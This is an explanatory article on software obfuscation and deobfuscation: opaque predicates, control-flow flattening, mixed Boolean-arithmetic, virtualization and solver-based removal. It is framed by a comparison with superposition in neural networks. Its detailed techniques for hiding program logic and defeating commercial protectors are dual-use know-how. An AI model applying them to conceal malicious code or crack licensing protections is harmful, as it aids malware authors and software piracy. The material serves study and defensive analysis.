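# Deobfuscation of protected software and superposition as natural obfuscation

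## What is being compared when superposition is called natural obfuscation?

Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its logic is harder to recover. In deobfuscation, an analyst starts from the obfuscated program and tries to produce a simpler one with the same behaviour. Researchers attribute superposition to artificial neural networks, meaning that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions to store them in. The features therefore overlap, and a person who inspects the network's internal numbers finds several features mixed together.

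Someone analyzing protected software and someone studying a neural network are in clearly similar positions. Each has a working system and can inspect every number in it, but still cannot say how it works. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on details of both fields. Deobfuscation is the older field and the easier one to start with.

### Source code, binaries and control-flow graphs

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. The source code has names for variables and functions, comments for colleagues, and visible structures such as loops and if-statements. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine code, a long sequence of small instructions such as "load the value at this address", "add these two values" or "jump to that instruction if the result was zero". The resulting file is called the binary. Vendors ship the binary and usually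 keep the source code private.

An analyst who has only the binary begins with disassembly, which turns the bytes back into a readable list of instructions. Most of this is mechanical, but the disassembler has to identify which bytes are instructions and where each function begins. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) treats these decisions as a separate research problem.

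The analyst's tool then builds a control-flow graph. It divides the list into blocks of instructions that always run in order from first to last, and draws an arrow for every jump from one block to another. An if-statement appears as a block with two arrows leaving it, and a loop appears as an arrow back to an earlier block. An experienced analyst learns a lot about a function from the shape of this graph alone, which is why several obfuscation techniques target it.

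A decompiler then translates the instructions into a form that does not depend on the processor, rebuilds loops and conditions from the graph, infers each value's data type, and prints the result as C-like code.

### What a compiler loses and what an obfuscator hides

Ordinary compilation already makes a program hard to read, without anyone intending it. Compilation removes comments and most names and types. A compiler may also copy one function into the body of another or unroll a loop into repeated instructions to make the program run faster.

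*Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) gives the example of `rtp_sess_ssrc`, a function from software for streaming audio and video. After compilation and decompilation, the function keeps its name, but its argument is called `param_1`, and the data field it reads appears only as the number stored four bytes after `param_1`. Many vendors also strip the binary, deleting the table of names that the compiler left in the file, so the decompiler calls the function `FUN_00100d30` instead. The decompiled code still shows that the function returns zero if its argument is zero and the stored number otherwise, but it no longer shows that this number identifies the source of a media stream.

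Some of this loss is permanent because different source programs can compile to the same machine code, as *DIRE* (2019), a paper on guessing variable names, points out. No procedure can then determine which program was the original. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models as decompilers, therefore sets the more practical goal of producing a readable program that does the same thing. An analyst can deduce structure from what the binary still contains but has to guess names, and the methods researchers use are consistent with this difference. Among the studies that Shimane and colleagues reviewed, 28 rebuild loops and conditions by classical program analysis and one does so with machine learning, whereas learned models dominate the recovery of names.

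Some compiled formats lose much less. Java programs are distributed as instructions for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor, and these instructions keep most of what was in the source. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1997) gave this as their reason for building an obfuscator, a tool that deliberately makes code hard to read, since the compiler did not. The motives have changed little since. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) lists protecting intellectual property, deterring tampering and making reverse engineering harder.

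An obfuscated program must still run, so an obfuscator can delete names, which the processor doesn't need, but not the computation. It can only rearrange, pad or disguise the computation, for instance by adding misleading branches or translating the code into a private instruction set. Whatever the program needs to produce its output is still in the file or reaches the program while it runs.

"Lost" and "hidden" therefore differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. One is whether anybody meant to make the program harder to read, and the other is whether a patient analyst can still find the information. Stripping a binary can be deliberate concealment, but it also removes the names for good. *SK2Decompile* (2025), which describes a decompiler built on language models, calls the practice standard and notes that a program does not need the deleted tables to run. Vendors strip their binaries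 both to make the files smaller and to frustrate analysts. With compiler optimisation, nobody intends to hide anything, and the logic is all still present, though harder to read.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. The weights are the numbers that stay fixed after training, and each sets how strongly a value in one layer affects a value in the next. The activations are the values the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every input. A neuron is a single position in a list of activations.

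No programmer chooses a trained network's weights, and there was never any source code behind them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs.

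If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations on one input are a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as more of one and less of another. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction, and the further the activations reach along it, the more strongly the network represents the feature. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on interpretability, gives as examples a gender direction in word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) and neurons in vision models that detect curves. The curve detector is more convenient to study because it lines up with one neuron, which researchers can examine alone.

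Barez and colleagues require more than a matching pattern to call something a feature: artificially strengthening or weakening it should also change the behaviour connected with it. They regard treating features as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite research that found representations of other shapes.

Many neurons are harder to interpret than the curve detector. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry, so its activation alone does not show which of them is present. Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation for such neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features cannot each have their own neuron, and every neuron ends up helping to represent several. This overlap causes what researchers call interference, in which reading one feature also picks up traces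 of the other active features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that the rest of the network can still read its value through the interference.

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Barez and colleagues write that superposition is not an established fact in large language models, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose a layer of a thousand neurons represents only fifty features but spreads each of them over many neurons. Every neuron would look polysemantic, but an analyst could rotate the coordinate axes until each feature had its own axis. Superposition is the harder case in which the layer represents more features than it has neurons,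 such as ten thousand, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

### Olah's comparison with a compiled program

Interpretability researchers have long described their work as reverse engineering. When asked on the podcast AXRP in 2023 what mechanistic interpretability is, Neel Nanda began by comparing it to working back from a compiled binary to its source code. Chris Olah, whose earlier project on circuits in vision models helped found the field, gave the fullest statement of the idea in an informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which matches the parts of a program with the parts of a network. The table lists his pairs and explains the likeness behind each.

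| Conventional program | Neural network | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters (chiefly the weights) | A finite set of numbers that fixes what the system does on every input |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | The fixed machinery that carries out what those numbers prescribe |
| Memory | Activations | The intermediate values of one particular run |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | The unit to which a reader tries to give a meaning |

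Comparing a network's parameters to a program's binary helps address a worry about scale. A network accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them all. The same is true of most software, but reverse engineers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one. Olah concludes that reading a network should be possible in principle, but at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large program.

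Olah's main argument concerns variables. A reader can't understand the statement `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, a weight describes only how strongly one activation affects another, so it is meaningful only to someone who understands both activations. A reverse engineer working on a binary without names has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. An interpretability researcher has to do the same with activations, which Olah calls arguably the central task of the field. He can imagine a reader coping, with difficulty, with a program written as one giant function, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables terrifying.

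In ordinary programs, most bytes in memory hold one thing, partly because programmers prefer it and partly because processors work on whole bytes. Similarly, a neuron in a network often represents a single feature. Many layers apply a simple non-linear rule to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Polysemantic neurons are the exception, and Olah compares the difficulty they cause to that of a program with a strange memory layout.

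Suppose a payroll program scattered the bits of each salary over thirty-two bytes and filled the remaining bits of those bytes with pieces of dates and addresses. An analyst who examined the memory byte by byte would correctly conclude that every byte means several unrelated things, but would find the salaries only after working out which bits belong together. Neurons are much like these bytes, but the comparison understates the problem in one respect, because scattered bits stay separate while overlapping features disturb each other's values.

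The essay offers intuitions and reports no experiments. It compares networks with compiled programs in general and does not mention obfuscation. A strange memory layout could come from an obfuscator, but it could equally come from an old machine with little memory or a programmer with odd habits.

Researchers can check results more fully in deobfuscation than in work on superposition, because a language model trained on ordinary text comes with no known correct answer to compare against. They can test a decompiler on programs whose source they already have, and 89 of the 116 machine-learning studies that Shimane and colleagues examined in detail support their claims by comparing the output item by item with a reference.

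### Natural obfuscation as a description

Calling superposition "natural obfuscation" goes a step beyond what Olah said. The phrase, which is not an established term, describes how superposition makes a working computation hard to read, as an obfuscator would, although nobody introduced it for that purpose.

Several papers express similar ideas. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) says that superposition "scrambles human legibility", but uses "obfuscation" only for defences that engineers deliberately add to a model to protect privacy. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) attribute the apparent inscrutability of a network's computation to features that share neurons and interfere with one another, and they try to decipher that computation. Kirkpatrick (2019), in *On the possibility of obfuscating code using neural networks*, calls obfuscation "an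 inherent attribute of neural networks". He means their general incomprehensibility, not superposition, and he hoped to use it to hide malicious code.

Calling superposition natural obfuscation raises the questions of whether it hides a computation the way an obfuscator does, and whether deobfuscation methods help anyone read a neural network.

Whether superposition resembles obfuscation is a separate question from whether deobfuscation tactics work on neural networks. Recording what a program does while it runs helps with many kinds of unreadable code, whatever made the code unreadable, so a similar tactic might work on networks even if superposition resembles no obfuscator. Conversely, some deobfuscation tools work because they exploit the same few patterns that one particular obfuscator inserts everywhere. If training leaves no such regular patterns, those tools would be of little use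 on a network, however close the resemblance.

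## How do practical obfuscators hide a program's logic?

*A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, whose vocabulary researchers still use, defines what an obfuscator must preserve. The obfuscated program must finish and produce the same output whenever the original finishes normally, but it may behave differently if the original crashes or never stops. It may also be slower or larger, and may create extra files as long as the user does not notice them.

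A small function is enough to show the main techniques:

```
int f(int x, int y) {
    if (x > 10) return x + y;
    else        return x - y;
}
```

So `f(12, 5)` is 17 and `f(7, 5)` is 2. A decompiler shows this function almost as written, and its control-flow graph contains a single test.

### Potency, resilience, cost and stealth

To compare transformations, Collberg, Thomborson and Low began with potency, which is how much harder the new code is for a person to understand. Software engineers already used measures of complexity to keep code readable, and an obfuscator can try to raise the same measures. If E(P) is the complexity of a program and E(P′) that of its obfuscated version, the potency is E(P′)/E(P) − 1. If complexity is measured by the number of conditions, `f` has complexity 1, and a version with three conditions has a potency of 2.

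High potency is easy to achieve but of little use on its own. An obfuscator could add `if (5 == 2)` a hundred times, and a simple tool would delete every copy. Resilience measures how well a transformation resists an automatic deobfuscator, combining the effort of writing such a tool with the time and memory it needs to run. The highest rating, "one-way", is for transformations that permanently delete information, such as variable names. Cost is the extra time and memory that the obfuscated program uses.

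A year later, *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998) added stealth to the list, meaning how well the inserted code blends in with the rest of the program. A test of whether a 512-bit number is prime might defeat every automatic tool, but it would look so odd in most programs that a human analyst would notice it immediately.

Researchers still use the four criteria but don't agree on how to apply them. The survey *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) found no generally accepted way to measure potency, resilience or stealth. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) criticises four approaches to defining them and proposes a replacement. A paper that calls a transformation highly resilient is usually judging it against the deobfuscation tools of its time.

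### Opaque predicates

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome is known when the program is obfuscated but is hard for an analyst to work out. The condition "`x*(x+1)` is even", for example, is always true, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. It holds even when the sum or product is too large for a 32-bit processor, which keeps only the last 32 bits, because the very last bit alone determines whether a number is even.

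The obfuscator can use this condition to guard a line that never runs:

```
int f(int x, int y) {
    if (x*(x+1) % 2 == 0) {
        if (x > 10) return x + y;
        else        return x - y;
    }
    return 3*x - y;      // never runs
}
```

The control-flow graph now has two tests and three exits, and its shape doesn't show that one of the exits is fake. An analyst who doesn't realize this will try to work out when the function returns `3*x - y`.

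The taxonomy also describes a version in which both branches are correct. The obfuscator copies a piece of code, disguises the two copies differently and lets a condition choose between them. The program behaves the same whichever copy runs, but the analyst has to read both to find that out. Back Engineering's *VMProtect 2*, an analysis of a commercial protector, describes a real example in which both paths run the same meaningful instructions mixed with different useless ones.

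The evenness test has low resilience because a tool can decide it from that one expression. Collberg and colleagues built stronger predicates from pointers, values that record where something is stored in memory. The obfuscator adds a linked data structure to the program and moves two pointers, `p` and `q`, around in separate parts of it. The condition `p == q` is then always false, but to prove this a tool must show that the pointers can never point to the same place. No procedure can answer that kind of question exactly for every program. The pointer test is also stealthier, because Collberg and colleagues found that most conditions in a sample of Java programs were very simple, with comparisons of two pointers among the common patterns.

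### Control-flow flattening

Flattening hides the order in which blocks run. The obfuscator cuts the function into blocks, numbers them in any order and places them all inside one loop. A variable, here called `next`, decides which block runs on each pass:

```
int f(int x, int y) {
    int r, next = 3;
    while (1) {
        switch (next) {
            case 1: r = x - y; next = 2; break;
            case 2: return r;
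            case 3: next = (x > 10) ? 4 : 1; break;
            case 4: r = x + y; next = 2; break;
        }
    }
}
```

The call `f(12, 5)` runs blocks 3, 4 and 2 and returns 17, while `f(7, 5)` runs blocks 3, 1 and 2 and returns 2. In the control-flow graph, the dispatcher (the `switch` statement) has an arrow to every block, and every block except the last leads back to it. A flattened function's graph has this general shape whether or not the function contains loops. The calculations inside the blocks are still readable.

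The method comes from *Software Tamper Resistance* (Wang, Hill and colleagues, 2000), which addresses how to protect trusted programs that run on untrusted machines. A player might, for instance, alter an online game on his own computer without the game's server detecting it. To do this he has to understand the code, and the method is meant to keep him from recovering the control-flow graph, on which most further analysis depends. A tool can build the graph quickly from ordinary code because each jump specifies its target, but in flattened code it has to work out which values `next` can have at the end of each block.

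In the example, the jump targets are easy to find because each block sets `next` to a plain number. Wang and colleagues made this harder by reading the numbers from an array and adding pointers that the program might be using to change that array. They proved that finding the jump targets exactly is NP-hard when a program uses pointers freely, so no known method is fast in all cases. The proof concerns the worst case for analysts who read the program without running it. Wang and colleagues pointed out that someone who captures the first value of `next` can get around this difficulty by simulating the corresponding block to find the following value, and has to simulate each block only once. To slow this down, they suggested adding duplicate blocks that the program chooses between at random.

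Flattening has changed little since, although obfuscators now vary the dispatcher. The C obfuscator Tigress uses Wang's algorithm, and its *Flatten* manual page lists five kinds of dispatch. One replaces the `switch` with a table of addresses, and another makes every block a separate function. Tigress can also disguise `next` with opaque predicates, but does not do so by default.

### Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions

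After the first two transformations, an analyst can still see that the function adds and subtracts. A mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression disguises the operation itself by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. OR (`|` in C) gives 1 where at least one of two bits is 1, XOR (`^`) gives 1 where exactly one is, and NOT (`~`) flips every bit.

The obfuscator can replace `x + y` with `2*(x | y) - (x ^ y)`. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 5 is 0101. Their OR is 1101, or 13, and their XOR is 1001, or 9. Twice 13 minus 9 is 17, as it should be. To see that this always works, it is enough to check one pair of bits:

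| Bit of x | Bit of y | Sum | OR | XOR | 2 × OR − XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The third and last columns agree in every row, so the identity holds for each bit. A whole number is the sum of its bits, each multiplied by a power of two, so the identity also holds for whole numbers. It still holds when the arithmetic wraps around, because wrap-around removes multiples of 2³² from both sides.

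Zhou and Main, in *Diversity via Code Transformations*, turned this kind of check into a recipe for producing identities. The obfuscator picks several bitwise expressions and writes out their truth tables as columns. It then looks for whole-number coefficients that make the weighted sum of the columns zero in every row. For the columns x, y, x OR y and x XOR y, the coefficients 1, 1, −2 and 1 work, which gives the identity above. There are enormously many such combinations, so an obfuscator can use a different one each time. One of those that Zhou and Main list also leads to a disguise for subtraction, and the function becomes:

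```
int f(int x, int y) {
    if (x > 10) return 2*(x | y) - (x ^ y);
    else        return (x ^ y) + 2*(x | ~y) + 2;
}
```

Zhou and Main disguised the values as well. The program can store `a*x + b` instead of `x`, where `a` is odd so that the multiplication can be reversed in wrap-around arithmetic. With four-bit numbers, for example, multiplying by 3 and then by 11 restores the original, because 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. After several such steps, their version of a single addition consists of three long formulas with constants of up to ten digits. The method works only for integers, because floating-point numbers do not obey the same algebra.

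Zhou and Main worked for Cloakware, a company that protected software for digital television. Pirates in that field compare each update with the previous version to find what has changed. If the obfuscator disguises the same calculation differently every time, the comparison shows differences everywhere. Zhou and Main reported that the mathematics programs Maple and Mathematica could not simplify their examples, but conceded that someone could adapt such tools to do so. *Loki* (2022) still describes these expressions as difficult to simplify, although analysts have since written specialised tools for them.

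### Virtualization

In virtualization, the obfuscator invents an instruction set, translates a function into it and adds an interpreter to run the result. An analyst who disassembles the program finds the interpreter's code, but the function itself appears only as bytes that look like data.

A simple private machine for `f` might have eight instructions and do all its work on a stack, a list of values that grows and shrinks at one end. The obfuscator gives each instruction a random one-byte code. The whole function then takes up fourteen bytes, shown here in hexadecimal with the contents of the stack as the machine computes `f(12, 5)`:

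| Position | Bytes | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3A | push x | 12 |
| 1 | 07 0A | push the number 10 | 12, 10 |
| 3 | C4 | replace the top two values by 1 if the first is greater, otherwise by 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5E 0A | remove the top value and jump to position 10 if it was 0 | empty |
| 6 | 3A | push x | 12 |
| 7 | 91 | push y | 12, 5 |
| 8 | 22 | add the top two values | 17 |
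| 9 | 6D | return the top value | function returns 17 |
| 10 | 3A | push x | not reached |
| 11 | 91 | push y | not reached |
| 12 | B8 | subtract the top value from the one below it | not reached |
| 13 | 6D | return the top value | not reached |

The interpreter repeats three steps. It fetches the next byte, decodes it by finding the matching piece of code, and executes that piece:

```
vpc = 0;
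while (1) {
    op = bytecode[vpc]; vpc = vpc + 1;                      // fetch
    switch (op) {                                           // decode
        case 0x3A: push(x); break;                          // execute
        case 0x91: push(y); break;
        case 0x07: push(bytecode[vpc]); vpc = vpc + 1; break;
        case 0xC4: b = pop(); a = pop(); push(a > b); break;
        case 0x5E: t = bytecode[vpc]; vpc = vpc + 1;
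                   if (pop() == 0) vpc = t; break;
        case 0x22: b = pop(); a = pop(); push(a + b); break;
        case 0xB8: b = pop(); a = pop(); push(a - b); break;
        case 0x6D: return pop();
    }
}
```

Each case is a handler, and `vpc` is the virtual program counter, which holds the interpreter's position in the bytecode. The code resembles the flattened function, except that a handler serves every place in the original program that needs its operation, while a flattened block corresponds to only one place. If `f` contained fifty additions, all fifty would use the handler for `22`. The interpreter's control-flow graph would look the same if the bytecode described a different function.

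The taxonomy already included this technique in 1997, under the name "table interpretation". It estimated that each layer of interpretation makes code about ten times slower, and recommended the technique only for code that takes up little of the running time or needs very strong protection.

Modern protectors apply virtualization to finished binaries. *XuanJia* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how its own obfuscator and similar tools do this. The obfuscator reads the machine instructions of a chosen function and splits each into smaller operations. For instance, an instruction that adds a number from memory becomes a load, an addition and a store. The obfuscator then replaces the function's body with short code that starts the interpreter, which returns control to the normal program when it finishes. *XuanJia* has templates for 155 handlers but includes only the ones each protected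 program needs, so an analyst can't learn the full instruction set from one program.

### Threaded interpreters and randomized instruction sets

A loop around a large `switch` is easy to recognise, and according to Zou and colleagues protectors gave up this design for that reason. In a threaded interpreter there is no central dispatcher. Every handler ends with its own code for finding the next one. The handler for addition would look like this:

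```
add:  b = pop(); a = pop(); push(a + b);
      op = bytecode[vpc]; vpc = vpc + 1;
      goto *handler[op];
```

The last line jumps to the address that the table `handler` holds for the next instruction. Execution passes directly from handler to handler, so an analyst finds many scattered jumps and no central loop. VMProtect is an example of this change. In the version 2 program that Back Engineering analysed, every handler except the one that exits the virtual machine jumped to the same decoding routine. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis* (Kim, Lee and Cho, 2026) reports that the advanced edition of version 3.5 has no such routine.

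Protectors also change the instruction set from one program to the next. In another protected copy of `f`, the byte `22` might mean subtraction, so a translation table made for the first copy would give wrong results. VMProtect 2 also encrypts the bytecode with a key that changes after every value it decrypts, so anyone who starts decoding in the middle has the wrong key.

Much of the interpreter stays the same, however. Back Engineering found that every program protected with VMProtect 2 used one fixed processor register for the virtual program counter and another for the address of the handler table. Each program also decrypted the bytecode's address in three steps, though the steps differed between programs. An analyst can use such regularities to find the parts of an interpreter with an unfamiliar instruction set.

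### Packing and code generated at run time

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it starts. The processor needs the real instructions, so unless the hardware does the decryption, an analyst can let the program decrypt itself and then copy the result, as the taxonomy explains for encrypted code. Packing is often an outer layer around other obfuscation. *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing virtualization, assumes that the analyst has already dealt with it.

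Other protectors keep generating code while the program runs. To save time, some interpreters translate frequently used bytecode into machine code and keep it in a cache. Ghosh, Hiser and Davidson (2017) warn in *Software Protection for Dynamically-Generated Code* that an attacker may be able to modify this cached code, and they propose a defence. Some obfuscators also keep rewriting the program as it runs, which University of Arizona teaching notes call dynamic obfuscation. This is aimed at analysts who watch the program run, whereas flattening and opaque predicates mainly hinder those who read the file.

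### Who uses the tools

VMProtect and Themida are commercial protectors built around virtualization. Software companies buy such tools to guard their intellectual property, and malware authors use virtualization to delay analysis of their programs. Sudhir and colleagues analysed one malicious program protected with VMProtect. It had been in VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files, since 2018, but they believe nobody had analysed it thoroughly before.

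Tigress is an academic tool that transforms C source code and lets the user choose every option, so researchers can produce large numbers of obfuscated programs whose originals they know. Sudhir and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 such programs.

Obfuscator-LLVM works inside the LLVM compiler, on the intermediate code between source and machine instructions, so it suits developers building their own software. Trail of Bits' *ReMASTering Applications by Obfuscating during Compilation* (2014) describes a similar tool for iPhone apps and argues that this approach is more reliable than rewriting a finished binary, because the compiler can always tell instructions from data. In a blog survey of these techniques, the programmer chris124567 (2021) gives examples of what companies want to hide in software they must give users: Snapchat's algorithm for generating tokens for requests to its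 servers, and the private key in Widevine, which controls the copying of films.

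## How are opaque predicates, flattened control flow and scrambled arithmetic undone?

The function `f`, disguised in the previous section, returns `x + y` if `x` is greater than 10 and `x - y` otherwise. An analyst can undo the opaque predicate by proving that one branch never runs, the flattening by working out which block follows which, and the scrambled arithmetic by finding a shorter formula that gives the same values. Much of this work relies on two general methods, symbolic execution and SMT solving.

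### Running a program on symbols

Symbolic execution runs code on variables instead of concrete values. An ordinary run of `f(12, 5)` produces 17. A symbolic run starts with two unknowns, X and Y, and produces the formulas X + Y for X > 10 and X − Y for X ≤ 10. At each test the tool can follow both branches, and it records the condition for reaching each one, called a path constraint.

An SMT solver searches for values that make a formula true. It returns "satisfiable" with the values if it finds them, or "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exist. It may also run out of time. To learn whether `f` can return 100 through its second branch, an analyst asks the solver for values with X ≤ 10 and X − Y = 100. The solver might return X = 0 and Y = −100.

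The tool in *ReSMT* (Somech and Katz, 2025) translates machine code into formulas, using a new variable for each step. The paper gives the example of a program that loads one number into a processor register and then replaces it with a different one. A formula with a single variable for the register would require it to equal both at once, so the solver would report that the program cannot run. The tool also represents values as bit vectors, numbers with a fixed count of bits, so that arithmetic wraps around as it does on the processor.

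### Proving that a branch never runs

The version of `f` with an opaque predicate returns `3*x - y` only if `x*(x+1)` is odd. The analyst therefore asks whether any 32-bit `x` makes the product odd. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for such queries, the question is:

```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(define-fun product () (_ BitVec 32)
    (bvmul x (bvadd x #x00000001)))
(assert (= ((_ extract 0 0) product) #b1))
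(check-sat)
```

The `assert` line requires the last bit of the product to be 1. The solver returns `unsat`, because the product is always even. If the line requires a last bit of 0 instead, the solver returns `sat`, for instance with `x = 0`. The test therefore always succeeds.

Two techniques then remove it, both of which compilers use to speed up ordinary programs. Constant propagation replaces an expression with its value when that value is known, which turns the test into `if (1)`. Dead-code elimination deletes instructions that cannot run or whose results are never used. Here it deletes `return 3*x - y`, which can no longer run, and then the multiplication, whose result is no longer used, leaving only the original function.

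### Searching backwards from a branch

In a real program, thousands of instructions may come before the branch being analyzed. A tool that executes all of them symbolically builds very long formulas, and the number of possible paths can double at every test.

Including the whole path also means that the solver checks whether a branch is impossible on that path rather than in the whole program. Suppose a program tests `x > 10` and a little later tests `x > 5`. In a run with `x = 12`, the path already requires `x` to be greater than 10, so the second test cannot fail. A solver given the full path will report the other branch as impossible, although a run with `x = 3` takes it.

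*Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) compares two ways to find impossible branches in a recorded run of 115,000 instructions. Forward symbolic execution took almost 18 hours and reported more than 7,000. The paper's own method, backward-bounded symbolic execution, took about four minutes and reported 54.

The method starts from one recorded run, which gives a partial control-flow graph. For a test that always went the same way, the tool steps back through at most *k* instructions and collects the calculations that determine the condition. It treats every value set before those instructions as unknown and uses a solver to check whether the test could go the other way. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the tool marks the test as opaque. Looking further back along the same path would only add constraints, so the other outcome would remain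 impossible.

A bound that is too small makes the tool miss opaque predicates. The evenness test adds 1, multiplies, isolates the last bit, compares and jumps. If the search covers only the last three instructions, the product is an unknown number, and the solver can assign it an odd value. The search must also cover the addition and multiplication to show that the product is always even.

The tool can also mistake a genuine test for an opaque one, because the graph contains only the paths that ran. Suppose a program sets `mode` to 1 on the recorded path and to 2 on another, and later tests `mode == 2`. A short search never reaches the assignment, so the tool treats `mode` as unknown and draws no conclusion. A longer search reaches `mode = 1`, the only assignment in the graph, and the tool wrongly reports that the test can never succeed. Bardin, David and Marion (2017) gave the same two causes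 of error, a small *k* and an incomplete graph, when they presented the work at a conference.

To measure both errors, David and colleagues used 100 ordinary Unix command-line programs, along with five small programs that they obfuscated 20 times each with Obfuscator-LLVM. They knew where the obfuscator had inserted predicates, including the evenness test used here, and assumed that every test in the ordinary programs was genuine.

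| Bound *k* | Opaque predicates missed, out of 5,556 | Genuine tests marked opaque, out of 5,183 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,653 | 30 |
| 8 | 995 | 196 |
| 12 | 11 | 293 |
| 16 | 0 | 372 |
| 50 | 12 | 725 |

At *k* = 16 the tool found every opaque predicate, averaging 0.018 seconds per query. At *k* = 50 some queries timed out, and the tool classified those tests as genuine. The 372 false alarms at the best setting were about 7% of the genuine tests. An analyst who deleted every branch the tool marked as impossible would therefore remove some code that the original program can run.

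Recording a run also helps with code that changes itself. The packer ASPack contains an instruction that sets a register to zero, followed by a jump that happens only if the register is not zero. Anyone reading the file would conclude that the program never takes the jump. But the running program overwrites the zero in that instruction with a one, so it takes the jump when execution returns there.

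David and colleagues found pairs of conditional jumps to the same address in the packer ACProtect, the first taken on "less than" and the second on "greater than or equal". Execution reaches the second jump only if the first condition was false, so it always takes the second jump. A tool has to look back past the first jump to discover this, because neither condition is opaque on its own.

The method's largest test was X-Tunnel, a malicious program linked to the 2016 break-in at the US Democratic National Committee. X-Tunnel needs a connection to its operators' server, so David and colleagues built the graph from the disassembled file instead of running the program. In two obfuscated samples they found only two kinds of opaque predicate. One is 7*y*² − 1 ≠ *x*², which always holds because the left side leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4, while a square leaves 0 or 1. Wraparound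 in 32-bit arithmetic doesn't change these remainders, because 2³² is a multiple of 4.

In the larger sample, the tool classed 24% of about 507,000 instructions as dead and another 20% as used only to compute predicates. Roughly 279,000 remained, compared with 232,000 in an earlier, unobfuscated version of the program. The analysis took under two hours. Because the obfuscator had used just two formulas, David and colleagues could check the results by matching patterns. They found that the tool had wrongly marked 8.6% of the conditional jumps as opaque and had missed opaque predicates in another 3%.

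### Reconnecting flattened blocks

To restore the original graph of the flattened `f`, the analyst has to find the state variable `next`, work out its value at the end of each block, and replace each trip through the dispatcher with a direct jump.

Even if a binary doesn't contain the name `next`, an analyst can recognise the variable from how the program uses it. The dispatcher compares it with many constants, and most blocks write to it just before they jump back. The constants need not be small or consecutive. In a flattened sorting function printed in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), one block sets a variable to 665264761.

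The function starts with `next = 3`, so the analyst executes block 3 symbolically and then does the same for every block whose number turns up:

| `next` on entry | Work done by the block | `next` on exit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 4 if x > 10, otherwise 1 |
| 4 | r = x + y | 2 |
| 1 | r = x − y | 2 |
| 2 | return r | none |

If the obfuscator had added a fake block 5, it would not appear in the table, because no reachable block sets `next` to 5. The analyst now connects the blocks directly:

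```
b3: if (x > 10) goto b4; else goto b1;
b4: r = x + y; goto b2;
b1: r = x - y; goto b2;
b2: return r;
```

Nothing reads `next` any more, so dead-code elimination removes it along with the dispatcher. Moving the return into each branch and replacing `r` with its value restores the original function.

If block 4 contained `next = next ^ 6` instead of `next = 2`, the new value would depend on the old one. But block 4 runs only when `next` is 4, so the new value is always 4 XOR 6, which is 2. Constant propagation still finds this value if the analyst carries the entry value into the block. Wang and colleagues' array of block numbers is harder to resolve because the program might have changed the array.

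An analyst who cannot calculate the values can collect them from recorded runs and then check that the list is complete. For block 3, the runs might show the values 4 and 1. The analyst then asks the solver whether `next` could have any other value when the block ends. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", there are only two jumps to draw. David and colleagues suggest their backward search for this check, but they tested it only on opaque predicates and altered function returns. Because the search can wrongly report an outcome as impossible, the check may also miss a jump.

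### Solving linear MBA expressions

Symbolic execution does not shorten scrambled arithmetic. Given `2*(x | y) - (x ^ y)`, it returns the same expression with X and Y in it. A solver can check whether the expression equals `x + y`, but the analyst has to guess that answer first, and longer disguises can make even the check impractical. In *MBA-Blast*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) disguised `x + y` as a long formula that also contained an irrelevant variable `z`, and the widely used solver Z3 could not confirm the equality within five hours.

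A much faster method exists for linear MBA expressions, which are sums of bitwise expressions, each multiplied by a constant. The disguise for `x + y` is linear, with the constants 2 and −1.

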